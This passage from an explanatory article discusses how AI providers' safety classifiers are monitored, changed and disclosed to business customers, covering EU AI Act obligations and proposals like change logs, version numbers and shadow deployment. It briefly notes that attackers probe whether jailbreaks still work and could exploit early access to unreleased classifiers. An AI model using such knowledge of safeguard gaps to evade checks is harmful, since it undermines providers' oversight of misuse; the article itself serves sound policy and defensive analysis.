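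Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud platform for storage and data transfer. They also need people to handle the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Applying doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic is presumably less able to detect patterns of misuse in their traffic.

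Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rates and cites no independent test. The praise it quotes comes from customers who helped design the system, and they are better placed to judge whether it meets their privacy rules than whether it catches attackers. The announcement also doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert. A bank has good reason to stop a thief using its account, but if a company's own managers were behind the misuse, the company would receive the warnings about itself.

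OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers. OpenAI would learn of a problem directly, which could help when a customer is dishonest, but customers would have to trust that the signal contains no more than OpenAI says.

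### What the law and contracts require

The EU AI Act gives integrators a right to information about a model but no right to keep it unchanged. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to give integrators up-to-date documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must include acceptable uses, input and output formats and, where applicable, "versions of relevant software". A safety classifier might count as relevant software, but the article sets no notice period for changing one.

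The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories promise to update a model's documentation when relevant details change and to keep earlier versions for ten years. If an integrator asks for more information it needs to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, signatories should answer within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. A reply within that time would help the hiring tool's maker prepare a compliance file, but it would come much too late if the tool had just stopped working.

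The Act generally treats software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hiring tool's maker will be responsible for its accuracy and robustness, even though another company can change the model's behaviour. Article 25 requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the makers need to comply. The hiring tool's maker could use this to ask for notice of changes to safeguards, although the article does not mention such notice.

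Otherwise, integrators depend on the contract and the provider's published policies, such as retirement notice periods and Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights fixed. That promise doesn't cover classifiers. A contract clause that freezes the model version, which FINOS recommends, wouldn't cover them either unless it also mentioned safeguards. A large bank may be able to negotiate a better clause, but a small integrator usually has to accept the standard terms.

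### Making changes visible and testable

A public change log would be the easiest improvement. Each entry could give the date, the policy area and whether the safeguard became stricter or looser, which would have answered most of Donoher's question. Attackers would learn little from it, because they can already test whether a jailbreak still works.

A log is less useful when a provider introduces a change gradually, because two customers may have different safeguards on the same day. The provider could solve this by including a safeguard version number in every response. Researchers could publish the number with their results, and integrators could check whether a rise in refusals began with a new version. Researchers could also use the number to explain a failed replication, but they couldn't run an exact one without access to the old safeguards. Keeping old classifiers available for that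 purpose would be risky, except perhaps for approved researchers.

Advance notice is harder to combine with security. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, two weeks' notice leaves every deployment exposed for two more weeks. Providers therefore need to be able to skip notice in an emergency and explain the change afterwards, and integrators need to know in advance what counts as an emergency. A severity scale could help define this. For example, a provider could promise to act immediately on jailbreaks it rates high or critical on Anthropic's draft scale and to give a week's notice of other changes. Notice is easier to give for planned changes, such as the biology classifier that Anthropic spent several weeks improving before August 2026.

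A test endpoint would let integrators try new safeguards on their own requests before the provider adopts them for everyone. Azure already offers part of this. The moderator who answered Donoher noted that, since February 2025, customers have been able to choose a filter configuration for each request, so they can compare two settings. This may not let them try a classifier that Microsoft hasn't released. Opening unreleased classifiers to everyone would give attackers time to find weaknesses before launch, so a provider would have to limit access to customers it had verified.

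Shadow deployment might achieve much of this with less risk. The provider could run a new classifier on live traffic without blocking anything, and tell each integrator what share of its requests the classifier would have stopped. If the hiring tool's maker learned that, say, 2% of its CVs would soon be blocked, it could arrange a fallback or report the false positives before any candidate was affected. The provider would need to keep only a count for each customer, so it could do this even under a zero data retention agreement, provided the agreement allowed such counts.
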